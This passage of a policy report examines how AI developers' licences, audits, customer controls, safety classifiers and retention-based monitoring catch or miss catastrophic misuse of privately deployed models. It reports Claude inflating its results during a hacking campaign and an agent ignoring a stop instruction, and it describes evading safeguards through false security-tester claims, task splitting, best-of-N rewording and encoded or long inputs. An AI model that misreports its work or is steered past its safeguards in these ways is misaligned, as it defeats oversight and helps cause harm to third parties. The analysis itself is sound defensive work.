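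These rules would fill much of the gap left by the rest of the contract. ConductAtlas found the reporting and cooperation duties still in place in September 2026. However, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* lists every version up to Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, as an ordinary general-purpose model, like Large 3, so the duty to cooperate and the power of withdrawal do not apply to these models. A customer could read the 48-hour duty as covering them too, since it refers to "any Serious Incident", but the sentence before it limits it to models with systemic risk.

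The duty also begins late, because the terms use the legal definition of a serious incident, and the EU's AI Act defines one by harm that has already occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A customer that caught an employee partway through designing a pathogen would probably not have to report it.

Mistral's terms also bar customers from reporting a serious incident involving a Mistral product to the authorities that enforce AI law, unless the law requires the report. If it does, and the incident concerns a model covered by the AI rules, the customer must try to notify Mistral first. A single reporting channel may prevent duplicate or confused reports. But a customer that voluntarily warned a regulator could breach its contract, and if customers stay silent for that reason, the regulator would depend on Mistral to pass on their warnings.

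#### Paying customers to keep logs

IBM does not require logging either. In its general terms for foundation models, IBM "recommends" that customers use its guardrails, filtering and logging tools. But under the Orchestrate licence, if someone sues a customer for patent or copyright infringement over a model's answer, IBM will cover the claim only if the customer had switched on all the recommended filters and logs. The customer must also hand over the relevant records when IBM asks.

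A customer's lawyers will therefore have a financial reason to insist on logging, and the developer does not need to inspect anything until a claim arises. IBM uses this incentive to deal with infringement claims. The same incentive could work for dangerous misuse if, for example, a developer offered better liability terms to customers that keep tamper-resistant logs and report attempts to make weapons. The three companies' published terms contain nothing like this.

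### What an audit can find

All three companies reserve the right to inspect how a customer uses their software. Cohere, or an auditor it chooses, may check compliance with the whole licence, including the usage policy, and the customer must give reasonable help. Mistral may enter a direct customer's premises and computer systems. IBM can demand a yearly report on where its software is installed and then check the report at every site.

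Software companies have long used audits to find customers who run more copies than they paid for, and these audit clauses still reflect that purpose. IBM's is under the heading "Charges, Taxes, Payment, and Verification". If an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral's terms allow it to charge additional fees or order the destruction of unauthorised copies. Mistral's regular usage reports count units such as seats, pages and computing nodes. Cohere cannot require customers to include confidential information from prompts or answers in their usage reports.

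An auditor can count installed copies fairly reliably, but can find misuse only with records of what people asked the model. None of the three companies clearly requires customers to keep those records. If the bank in the earlier example never logged prompts, Cohere's auditor could search its servers and find no trace of the request for attack code, so a clean audit would be very weak evidence that the model had not been misused.

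Cohere's licence gives the company the right to access and process a customer's prompts to check compliance with the usage policy. Cohere could use that right directly on its own servers, but in a private deployment it cannot read the prompts unless the customer hands them over.

Audits under Mistral's reseller terms are narrower. A third-party auditor checks compliance with the licence grant and with the rules on destroying copies after termination, at most once a year and with 30 business days' notice. Those six weeks are enough time to buy missing licences, which may be all Mistral wants, but also to delete incriminating logs.

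Mistral's reseller terms may limit the customer's own checks too. They forbid "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of Mistral's products. The clause is presumably meant to protect Mistral from hackers, but a cautious lawyer could read it as forbidding a hospital to test whether its copy resists attempts to bypass the safety training. A customer that wants to run such tests should get written permission first.

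### How a developer would enforce the terms

Suppose again that a bank employee uses a Cohere model on the bank's premises to write code for attacking a payments network. Under the reseller licence, enforcement would go roughly as follows.

1. The employee breaks the usage policy. The bank has promised not to "permit" such use, so it might argue that it permitted nothing and was itself a victim.
2. Cohere finds out. It normally needs the bank to tell it, although a police investigation, a whistleblower or a news report could do so instead.
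3. Cohere gathers proof. It can demand an audit on ten days' notice, but the bank holds the logs, if there are any, and controls access to the building.
4. Cohere gives notice of the breach, which it can do without the bank's help. It may also suspend access, but the installed copy keeps running.
5. Cohere terminates the licence if the bank does not correct a material breach within 14 days. The bank may well correct it by dismissing the employee and tightening its controls, in which case the contract continues.
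6. The bank deletes the software within five days of termination. Cohere can ask for a certificate and can audit the bank for another year, but it still relies on the bank to disclose any backup copies.

Cohere can send the notice and end the licence on its own, but it usually depends on the customer to discover the misuse, prove it and delete the model. This is tolerable if the bank also wants to stop the employee. But if the bank's managers approved the attack, Cohere must ask them for evidence against themselves.

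If Cohere suspects a breach and each period is used in full, the process takes 29 days, with 10 for notice of an audit, 14 for correction and 5 for deletion, not counting the audit itself. Mistral's reseller terms allow about 42 calendar days for notice of an audit, 30 for correction and 7 for destruction, or about 79 days in total. Both companies could move faster by suspending the customer or going straight to court. Cohere's licence preserves its right to seek an injunction outside Ontario for violations of intellectual property or confidentiality, so a judge could order a customer to stop using the model. But the court would need evidence, and the order would work only if the customer obeyed it.

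Cohere's licence permits the company to build in "measures designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use". Such measures could reduce Cohere's dependence on the customer if they worked without the customer's help. The clause does not establish whether Cohere uses them.

#### Why a customer might stay silent

A bank that reports its employee's misuse gives Cohere evidence for suspension or termination. The licence also requires the bank to cover Cohere's losses if someone sues over a breach, or over any use of the model that results in death, injury or damage. The bank could therefore lose money by reporting honestly, and will often lose nothing by staying silent. Many industries have the same problem, so regulators sometimes treat companies leniently if they report their own failures quickly. Cohere could promise not to terminate the licence of a customer that promptly reports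 misuse and fixes the cause, but its public licence contains no such promise.

Cohere could add one, or a duty to keep logs, without renegotiating every reseller contract, because it may amend the licence by posting new terms on its website. Mistral's March terms let a customer object to a harmful change and stay on the old terms for up to a year, so a new safety duty could take that long to apply to everyone. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's main commercial terms dropped a similar right in September 2026. Under the new version, a customer that objects to a change must, in most cases, stop using the product before the change takes effect.

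#### Updates and modified models

A contract could also require customers to install safety updates, which would help the developer repair installed models. Cohere's licence doesn't require this. It lets a reseller stop supporting a customer that falls more than two updates behind, but the customer may keep running the old version. IBM's base licence is stricter, because a customer that replaces a program with an update must promptly stop using the old one, but the customer still chooses whether to install the update.

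The contracts are unclear about fine-tuning. Mistral's reseller terms allow customers to adapt a model but require them to destroy the adapted versions when the contract ends. The terms also forbid customers to bypass moderation mechanisms, but it is unclear whether this covers a customer whose fine-tuning on legal documents happens to weaken the model's refusals. Cohere's licence forbids customers to "modify" its products, which it defines to include customising and adapting them, yet Cohere supplies private customers with fine-tuning tools. The separate order form may give permission. Neither company's standard terms require customers to test a fine-tuned model for lost safeguards before using it.

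### The Miqu leak

In January 2024, an employee of a trusted Mistral customer leaked the weights of one of the company's models. An anonymous user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model, which had 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on the message board 4chan. People who tried it noticed that it expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. It also performed unusually well, and some suspected that it was Mistral Medium, then the company's best model, which Mistral offered only on its own servers.

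On 31 January, Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model came from Mistral. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, and described it as an old model that Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning compressed to run on cheaper hardware. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

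This relaxed response was probably sensible. Hobbyists had already downloaded the files, and they later converted them into other formats and fine-tuned new versions. Mistral could have terminated the customer's contract, demanded certified deletion and sued for damages, but none of this would have removed the copies from strangers' computers. Mistral had also lost little, since it was already working on better models. Mensch did not announce any action against the customer, and Mistral's contract with the customer is not public.

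Mistral seems to have learned of the leak from the public spread of the files, since outsiders were discussing the model's origin before Mensch confirmed it. The watermark may have helped prove where the files came from. A watermark that differs for each customer can show whose copy leaked, but Mensch did not say whether this one identified the customer.

In its current reseller terms, Mistral tells customers with access to weights that it uses measures such as watermarks to make each model traceable, and that these measures do not give it access to the customer's copy or data. A customer has more reason to guard the weights if it knows Mistral can trace a leak back to it. But watermarks do not help Mistral detect a customer that keeps the model on its own premises and uses it to plan an attack.

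### Can penalties after the harm prevent it?

The case for relying on contracts starts with who buys private deployments. A developer can check the identity of a bank, for example, before sending the weights, and the bank has money, a reputation and long-term relationships to lose. Its regulators can inspect it, often with powers that no software supplier has. Cohere's licence also excludes use from Russia, China, Iran and several other countries. These controls should screen out some bad customers, though not all.

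Contracts can also prevent harm, even though their penalties apply only afterwards. A company that expects to lose its licence and pay damages if the model is misused will train its staff, restrict access and watch for misuse. It may also depend on the developer for updates, which gives it another reason to comply. Deterrence can work reasonably well in ordinary cases, such as leaked customer data or a discriminatory hiring tool, because the harm is often visible and the company can usually pay for it.

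Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose misuse would cause $10 billion of harm, the customer has $500 million in assets, and there is a 50% chance that anyone traces the misuse to it. The most it can expect to pay is 0.5 × $500 million = $250 million, or 2.5% of the harm. A customer that considers only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect more than the defendant owns.

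The contracts can further reduce what a customer owes the developer. Mistral's September 2026 commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer paying €1 million a year might owe Mistral at most €1 million, subject to any exceptions. ConductAtlas also reports that Mistral removed an exception for breaches of confidentiality in August 2026, so the cap could apply to a leak of the weights. The reseller terms are tougher on the customer because they don't cap liability for breaches of confidentiality or of the use restrictions.

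Victims could still sue the customer under ordinary law, because a cap agreed between two companies does not bind outsiders. But they cannot enforce the contract. Mistral's reseller terms and IBM's base licence both exclude third-party rights. Only the developer can enforce the use restrictions, and it may hesitate to confront a customer that pays it well.

The contract's deterrent is weakest against the person most likely to cause a catastrophe. An employee who wants to release a pathogen has not signed the licence, does not expect to keep the job, and may not care whether the employer goes bankrupt. The contract can help stop that employee only if the threat of liability has persuaded the employer to install effective controls. If those controls fail, the developer may be entitled to terminate the licence and claim damages, but damages cannot undo the deaths that follow.

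## Would a customer's own controls catch catastrophic misuse?

Cohere rates malicious use of its models as unlikely because enterprises typically place controls on company systems. If those controls work, it matters much less that Cohere cannot see customers' requests. Whether they work depends on which controls firms have installed and what they installed them to detect.

### What firms usually run

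Large firms tend to have some version of the controls below. The last column shows how each applies to the bank employee who asks an internal assistant for code to attack a payments network.

| Control | Main purpose | Effect on the employee's request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, such as passwords and codes sent to a phone | Keep out people with stolen accounts | The employee passes, but the firm can link the request to a name |
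| Access limits | Keep staff out of systems and records they do not need | None, if the employee's job includes using the assistant |
| Logging | Give investigators a record after a fault or breach | Preserves the evidence if the firm records prompts, but raises no alarm |
| Data-leak prevention | Stop customer records, card numbers and source code from leaving the firm | None, because the request contains no company data and stays on the internal network |
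| Malware and network monitoring | Find malicious software and intruders on the firm's own systems | May catch the code if the employee runs it at work |
| Insider-risk team | Investigate staff suspected of theft, fraud or sabotage | May notice if the employee already looks suspicious for another reason |

Firms buy these controls mainly to protect themselves, but catastrophic misuse would mostly hurt other people. None of the controls specifically checks for weapons work or attacks on other organisations. A request for help growing a dangerous virus would leave even less evidence than the request for attack code, because there would be no program to run and no unusual network traffic.

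Some firms also monitor how their staff use AI, but usually to find "shadow AI", tools the firm has not approved. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends looking for it in network traffic, browser data, sign-on logs and expense claims. Those methods can detect an analyst pasting customer records into a public chatbot, but they would not flag the analyst's use of a model on the firm's own servers, because the firm has approved it.

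### How many firms control access to their AI

The most detailed recent figures come from IBM's latest annual study of data breaches, published on 29 July (IBM, 2026). It covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of them used access controls on AI models and data. About one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, such as limits based on a person's role.

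Other AI controls were no more common. Emerging Europe lists several from the same study:

- 38% had a strict approval process for new AI systems, down from 45% a year earlier;
- 32% had a finished AI policy;
- 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI;
- 25% had people try to make their AI systems misbehave, up from 22%;
- 19% coordinated their AI governance and security teams.

IBM sells identity, encryption and security software, so it gains if readers worry about these gaps. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research, relied on firms' own reports and did not sample them at random. Every firm in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures might be worse than average. But Ponemon thought its sample leaned towards firms with more mature security programmes, so ordinary firms could be worse still.

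The study also covers a different problem, that of attackers who break into a firm or steal its data, not staff who use a working model to attack someone else. A firm could have excellent access controls and still miss every dangerous request from an authorised user. But the study gives some idea of how quickly firms notice trouble. They took 247 days on average to identify and contain a breach, even though a breach hurts the firm and often leaves signs such as missing data or a ransom note. A firm has less reason to look for misuse that hurts only outsiders, and would probably take longer to find it.

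### Servers that anyone can use

Cohere's reasoning also assumes that the people using the model are employees. That fails if the customer leaves its server open to the internet.

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report by the security research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama servers exposed this way over 293 days. Nearly half advertised the ability to use tools, for example to run code or call other software. At least 201 used standard prompts that remove a model's safety limits.

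Of the servers in the total, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. An earlier one-day count in Censys' *Ollama Drama*, from September 2025, found 21,100, which is a better guide than the total to how many are open at any moment.

Many of these servers were on home networks, and the most common models came from Meta, Alibaba and Google, so the count is weak evidence about banks that run Cohere's models. Intruder, which sells security scanning, ran a search in 2026 that was more relevant to businesses. It looked for web addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm" and set out to examine about 1 million internet-facing services on just over 2 million hosts. It found an "alarming number" that looked freshly installed and required no login. The Hacker News (2026), which reported the findings in May, quotes Intruder's team as saying that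 AI infrastructure was more exposed and misconfigured than any other software it had investigated.

Outsiders are already looking for models on open servers. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes requests to decoy servers that all asked the question in the title. A sensible answer shows the sender that a working model is available, and Stevens thinks the aim is often to use the model rather than to break into it. If a stranger finds a hospital's open server this way, the hospital has no employee to discipline and may not know who sent the request.

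### The safety tools that developers supply

Ordinary security products do not look for dangerous requests, but Cohere, IBM and Mistral all supply tools that can. Each works differently.

#### Cohere's Safety Modes

Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)* describes a Safety Mode as an extra instruction sent to the model with the user's request. Cohere's *Safety Modes* gives the wording for Command A, a 2025 model. In strict mode, the model should avoid profanity, give no instructions for regulated or illegal activities, and reject requests involving violence, hate, misinformation or sex. Contextual mode, the default, allows information and creative writing on sensitive subjects but forbids anything that could "directly or indirectly lead to harmful outcomes". Both modes forbid child sexual abuse material.

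The instructions for Cohere's strict and contextual modes don't mention weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, though their general wording would cover them. Cohere illustrates the modes with a request to explain "in gory detail" how people died of the plague, which the model declines in strict mode and answers in contextual mode. That difference matters to a company worried about offensive content, but neither response would help anyone spread the plague.

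The customer's programmers choose the safety mode. Cohere no longer lets them turn the modes off in its newer models, and protections against core harms such as child abuse always apply. However, when the model uses tools or works from supplied documents, as businesses want many of their AI systems to do, the software switches to contextual mode even if the programmer chose strict mode. Cohere also warns that the modes are not optimised for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on, and advises customers to monitor it closely in sensitive settings.

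Cohere tested each mode with one set of prompts that the model should always answer and another that it should always refuse. *Command A* (2025) reports that the model was on the "Pareto frontier" in both modes, meaning that no rival in the comparison was better at both answering and refusing. The rivals differed by mode, and those for strict mode included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is good evidence that the modes were competitive in 2025, but the test covered ordinary refusals and not determined attackers.

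A refusal does not by itself alert anyone. Unless the customer logs and reviews refusals, an employee can keep rewording a request until the model complies. Someone who downloads the open Command A+ and runs it with other software could presumably leave out the safety instruction.

#### IBM's Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian is a separate model that checks whether a request or an answer meets a given description, such as "violence". A customer can use it to block text or send an alert. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* describes the version released in April 2026, an 8-billion-weight model that anyone may download.

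IBM's model has built-in safety categories for general harm, social bias, attempts to bypass safeguards, violence, profanity and unethical behaviour such as fraud. None specifically covers biological weapons or hacking. A customer can write its own category in plain English, but IBM says custom categories need testing. IBM trained and tested the model only in English, and warns that adversarial prompts may make it misbehave.

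IBM reports an average F1 score of 0.79 across its safety tests. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are really harmful, and recall (R), the share of harmful items that the filter flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect filter scores 1. A filter with precision and recall both at 0.79 would score 0.79. It would miss about one in five harmful items, and about one in five of its alerts would be false. Granite Guardian's scores range from 0.44 on one part of a test called XSTest to 1.00 on a small set of plainly harmful prompts. It scored 0.78 on prompts from HarmBench, which includes requests about weapons and cybercrime.

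#### Mistral's Shieldstral

Mistral's classifier, Shieldstral, is newer and more flexible. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) described it in July, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced its release on 4 August. It has 3 billion weights and fits on a single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a company that can run a large language model can easily run Shieldstral beside it.

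The customer writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and supplies the text or image to check. Shieldstral returns a score between 0 and 1. In its tests, Mistral counts any score above 0.5 as a yes, but customers can set their own threshold.

Shieldstral's developers trained it on about 54 million examples, many of them designed to teach fine distinctions. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) gives the example of two texts about ransomware, one explaining how to write and deploy it and the other analysing it so that defenders can detect it. Shieldstral should flag only the first as malware instructions. But it classifies only the text, so it cannot distinguish a defender who asks for working attack code to test a system from a criminal who asks for the same code.

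Calvi and colleagues report that Mistral's filter, Shieldstral, has an average F1 of 84.9% on text, equal to that of a rival with 20 billion weights. On a test of unfamiliar policies, which included weapons of mass destruction and four kinds of cybercrime, Shieldstral scored 91.3%. The larger rival scored 94.1% but is slower because it writes out its reasoning before answering. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* also reports a score of 99.4% on HarmBench's prompts, far above Granite Guardian's, though the two filters' developers may have run the test differently. Those prompts are all harmful, so the score does not show that Shieldstral avoids false alarms.

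Mistral says its Shieldstral classifier is less reliable on encoded text and very long documents, and that its quality varies across languages and subjects. An employee who knows the firm uses Shieldstral could try to evade it by encoding a request or spreading it through a long file.

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes Shieldstral as "self-hosted only", so the customer has to install it, write the questions and decide what happens after an alert.

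| | Safety Modes | Granite Guardian 4.1 | Shieldstral 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Adds an instruction to the model's prompt | A separate model checks the text | A separate model checks text or images |
| Catastrophic harms | Only through general bans on illegal or harmful help | No specific built-in category; customers can write one | Customers write the question; Mistral's tests include mass-casualty weapons and cybercrime |
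| Reported results | No compared rival better at both answering and refusing | F1 of 0.79 | F1 of 0.85 on text and 0.91 on unfamiliar policies |
| Who switches it on | On by default; the customer picks the mode | The customer | The customer |
| Who hears about a dangerous request | Nobody, unless the customer reviews refusals | Whoever the customer chooses | Whoever the customer chooses |

A bank that installed Shieldstral and wrote the right questions for it would have a reasonable chance of noticing a clumsy request for attack code. But if the bank thinks of AI safety as preventing rude or biased answers, it may never write a question about biological weapons.

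### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

High test scores can also give a misleading idea of how a filter will perform in an office, where almost every request is harmless.

Calvi and colleagues' figures for one test imply that Shieldstral wrongly flagged about one in eight of the items that did not break the policy in question. About 62% of the items did break it. Shieldstral caught 85.7% of those, and 92% of its alerts were correct. Out of 1,000 items, it would therefore correctly flag about 533 of the 622 violations and wrongly flag about 46 of the other 378. The test was deliberately hard, with items such as a text about kidnapping paired with a question about physical violence. Ordinary office requests should cause far fewer false alarms.

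Suppose a much more precise filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and catches 90% of harmful ones. A company's staff send 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 10 are harmful.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The filter has done well, but its reviewers would have to read about 112 alerts to find each real one. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,009 alerts would take 168 hours, or about a month of full-time work for one person.

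It is not obvious who at a customer would be qualified to review the alerts. A bank's security analysts can recognise malware and its compliance staff know about money laundering, but probably neither group can judge whether a question about growing viruses is dangerous. A small manufacturer may have neither kind of staff, and its IT manager may raise the alert threshold until the alerts stop.

Most firms would also receive far fewer than ten harmful requests a month if "harmful" means asking for help with mass violence. If there were one such request a year, it would have a 90% chance of triggering an alert, but reviewers would also receive about 12,000 false alerts that year, and many would have stopped reading carefully by the time the true one arrived.

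Firms can reduce the problem. A slower model that reasons before answering could check the 1,009 alerts before a person sees them, which would cost little because the model would read only the flagged requests. The firm could also group alerts by employee. If 5,000 employees sent 200 requests each, and one of them sent all 10 harmful requests, that person would trigger about nine alerts, while the others would average 0.2 each. If false alerts fell at random, only about six innocent employees would have three or more, so ranking employees by number of alerts would put the offender at the top.

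False alerts would cluster among people whose jobs involve dangerous subjects, such as the security team, and the firm would have to allow for that. The method also needs prompts logged under individual names. Many internal applications send every request to the model through one shared account, so prompts from 5,000 people would appear to come from one user.

### How Anthropic stopped an espionage campaign

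One case shows what a developer can do when it runs the model itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

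The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work in between. It searched for vulnerabilities, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

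The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. A filter that checks one request at a time could easily have passed most of them. However, the operation made several requests a second at its peak, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

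The next table compares how Anthropic responded with how it could have responded if the group had been running the model on its own servers.

| Anthropic's response | With a copy on the attackers' servers |
|---|---|
| Detected the sustained activity | Impossible; Anthropic would receive no requests |
| Mapped the operation over ten days | Impossible without the attackers' records |
| Banned accounts as it identified them | Impossible; the copy would keep running |
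| Notified affected organisations where appropriate | Impossible unless it learned of the victims some other way |
| Shared information with authorities and industry partners | Limited to what victims or investigators had already found |
| Improved its detection of cyberattacks | Possible from other evidence, but no use against this group |

Victims could still have discovered the intrusions through their own defences, and investigators might have traced them. But nobody would have had the attackers' full list of targets, or a way to cut off the tool during the attacks.

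This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. The monitoring also did not stop the successful intrusions in time. Anthropic described further misuse in a September 2026 report, which the malware encyclopedia Malpedia links to 37 tracked groups.

A customer's own controls would be more useful if attackers had broken into an honest customer's system and used its model. A hospital might notice several requests a second on a server that normally handles a few a minute, or see its machines connecting to unfamiliar networks. It could then unplug the server, which would be faster than asking a developer to act. But the hospital would see only its own part of the campaign, and detecting misuse across many accounts is one of the main benefits of a developer's monitoring.

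### What customers can do that developers cannot

When customers do monitor, they have an advantage over the developer because they know what their staff are supposed to be doing. A pharmaceutical company can tell whether a question about viral growth came from a virologist or an accountant, while a developer that sees the same question has much less context.

Customers with a narrow purpose can also be much stricter than a developer. Almost nobody at a bank needs help growing pathogens, so the bank could block the whole subject and have very few false alarms to review. A developer selling one model to banks, universities and vaccine makers cannot block it for all of them.

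After an alert, the customer can cut off the employee's access, and it can also compare the request with the employee's other work and question the employee and their manager. These checks can quickly settle whether a strange request was a crime, a joke or part of an approved security test.

Controls can also deter misuse without detecting it. An employee whose company may log prompts by name would be safer downloading an open-weight model at home. Cohere's low rating is therefore probably right for a typical employee at a well-run firm, mostly because of this deterrence rather than because anyone at the firm is watching for serious misuse.

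That reasoning does not hold in every case. The company's model may be more useful to a criminal than anything available at home, perhaps because the company has fine-tuned it on specialist research or connected it to laboratory data. An administrator may be able to delete the logs. An outsider using a stolen password has no job to lose, and the logs will record the activity under the account holder's name.

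It also does not cover a customer that bought the model to misuse it. The espionage group persuaded Claude that its members worked for legitimate security firms. If the group persuaded a developer's sales team of the same thing, it would receive the weights and control the logs, the filters and the staff who review the alerts.

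## Can misuse be detected without the developer reading customer data?

Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign from sustained activity on its own servers, where it could examine many requests together. Many business customers would prefer that the developer keep none of their prompts. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system meant to detect misuse while meeting that preference. The customer stores the records, and software reviews them so that the developer's staff don't have to read them. Both systems are for hosted deployment, so the developer or a cloud partner still runs the model and can cut a customer off.

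### The dispute over 30 days of records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for its most capable models, on every platform that offered them. The first models covered were Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. Companies with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they used these models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the records stayed with the cloud company.

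According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its employees could read the records by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as after software flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. The company still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

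Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. Regulated companies also faced a lot of paperwork, because letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts.

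On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would let it keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let enterprise customers hold the required records themselves. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that moving a mandatory copy is different from not having one. The objection is fair, because hackers can steal a copy and courts can demand it wherever it is. But for a bank that already stores millions of sensitive records, one more set under its own control is a much smaller problem than a set held by a supplier.

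Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Storage for 30 days remains the default, so "Drops" is too strong a word in the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The article attributes the change in retention policy to pushback from enterprises.

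While customers waited for the new system, Anthropic let eligible ones use its Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications. AWS allows this for eligible Bedrock customers until 31 December 2026. Anthropic had called stored records essential, so by its own reasoning it accepted weaker detection of misuse at some customers for up to four months. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that filters on single requests stayed on and that Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

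Both systems have since reached customers. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprises could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the release as a public beta, available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow.

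OpenAI had promised to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details would not be public until then. By late November, OpenAI listed the system as an option in its data rules and referred customers to an appendix of the paper, so it has evidently written one. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, which makes it hard to judge how much misuse either system catches.

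### Why one request is not enough

Both companies say that some misuse is visible only across several requests. Anthropic's simplest example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's refusals. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A system that discards each request after checking it cannot link the 300 variations, though the pattern would be obvious to anyone who saw them together.

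Other attackers spread a task over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a system administrator could ask either question, but the two together look more like preparation for a break-in.

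Stolen passwords cause a similar problem. A thief using an employee's account may send requests that each look ordinary, but a sudden change in how the account is used, such as activity at night or on unfamiliar subjects, may reveal the theft. The software can detect that change only if it has a record of the account's normal use.

AI agents can also cause harm without a human attacker. OpenAI mentions an agent that carries on after a user has told it to stop, which software can detect only if it still has the user's instruction. Misuse and malfunction can also be hard to tell apart. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent in that operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

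### How the two systems work

Details differ, but a request goes through roughly the same steps in both systems.

1. The customer sends a request to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Filters check that request on its own, as they did before.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the customer controls, or that only the customer's keys can unlock.
3. Software reads related conversations together and looks for signs of serious misuse.
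4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it sends the customer an alert. The customer's staff can then look up the conversations and investigate.
5. The developer or cloud company can restrict or suspend access if it has grounds to do so.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* set out the main differences.

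| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer |
| What the check reads | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| Who runs the check | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's cloud | OpenAI |
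| Who receives the alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only its category and severity |
| Review by the developer's staff | Not required | Only of content the customer shares, with exceptions |
| Who can suspend access | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI |

In both systems, software still reads the customer's prompts. The customer's keys protect stored records from a thief or a curious employee, but the software has to decrypt the text to check it. The customer therefore has to trust that nobody can see the decrypted text during the check. Wells Fargo's head of information security summed up the arrangement as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

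#### What the developer learns from an alert

OpenAI's staff might learn from its signal that a customer has triggered a high-severity alert for cyber misuse, but not whether a criminal was attacking a hospital or the customer's own security team was testing its defences. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act, and a customer that disagrees can appeal by sharing the relevant records.

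Customers can refuse to share data, but OpenAI reserves the right to end zero data retention for a particular customer on particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its software flags and have staff read it. However, OpenAI gives the customer written notice in advance, so a customer who was misusing the model would have time to stop or move elsewhere. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

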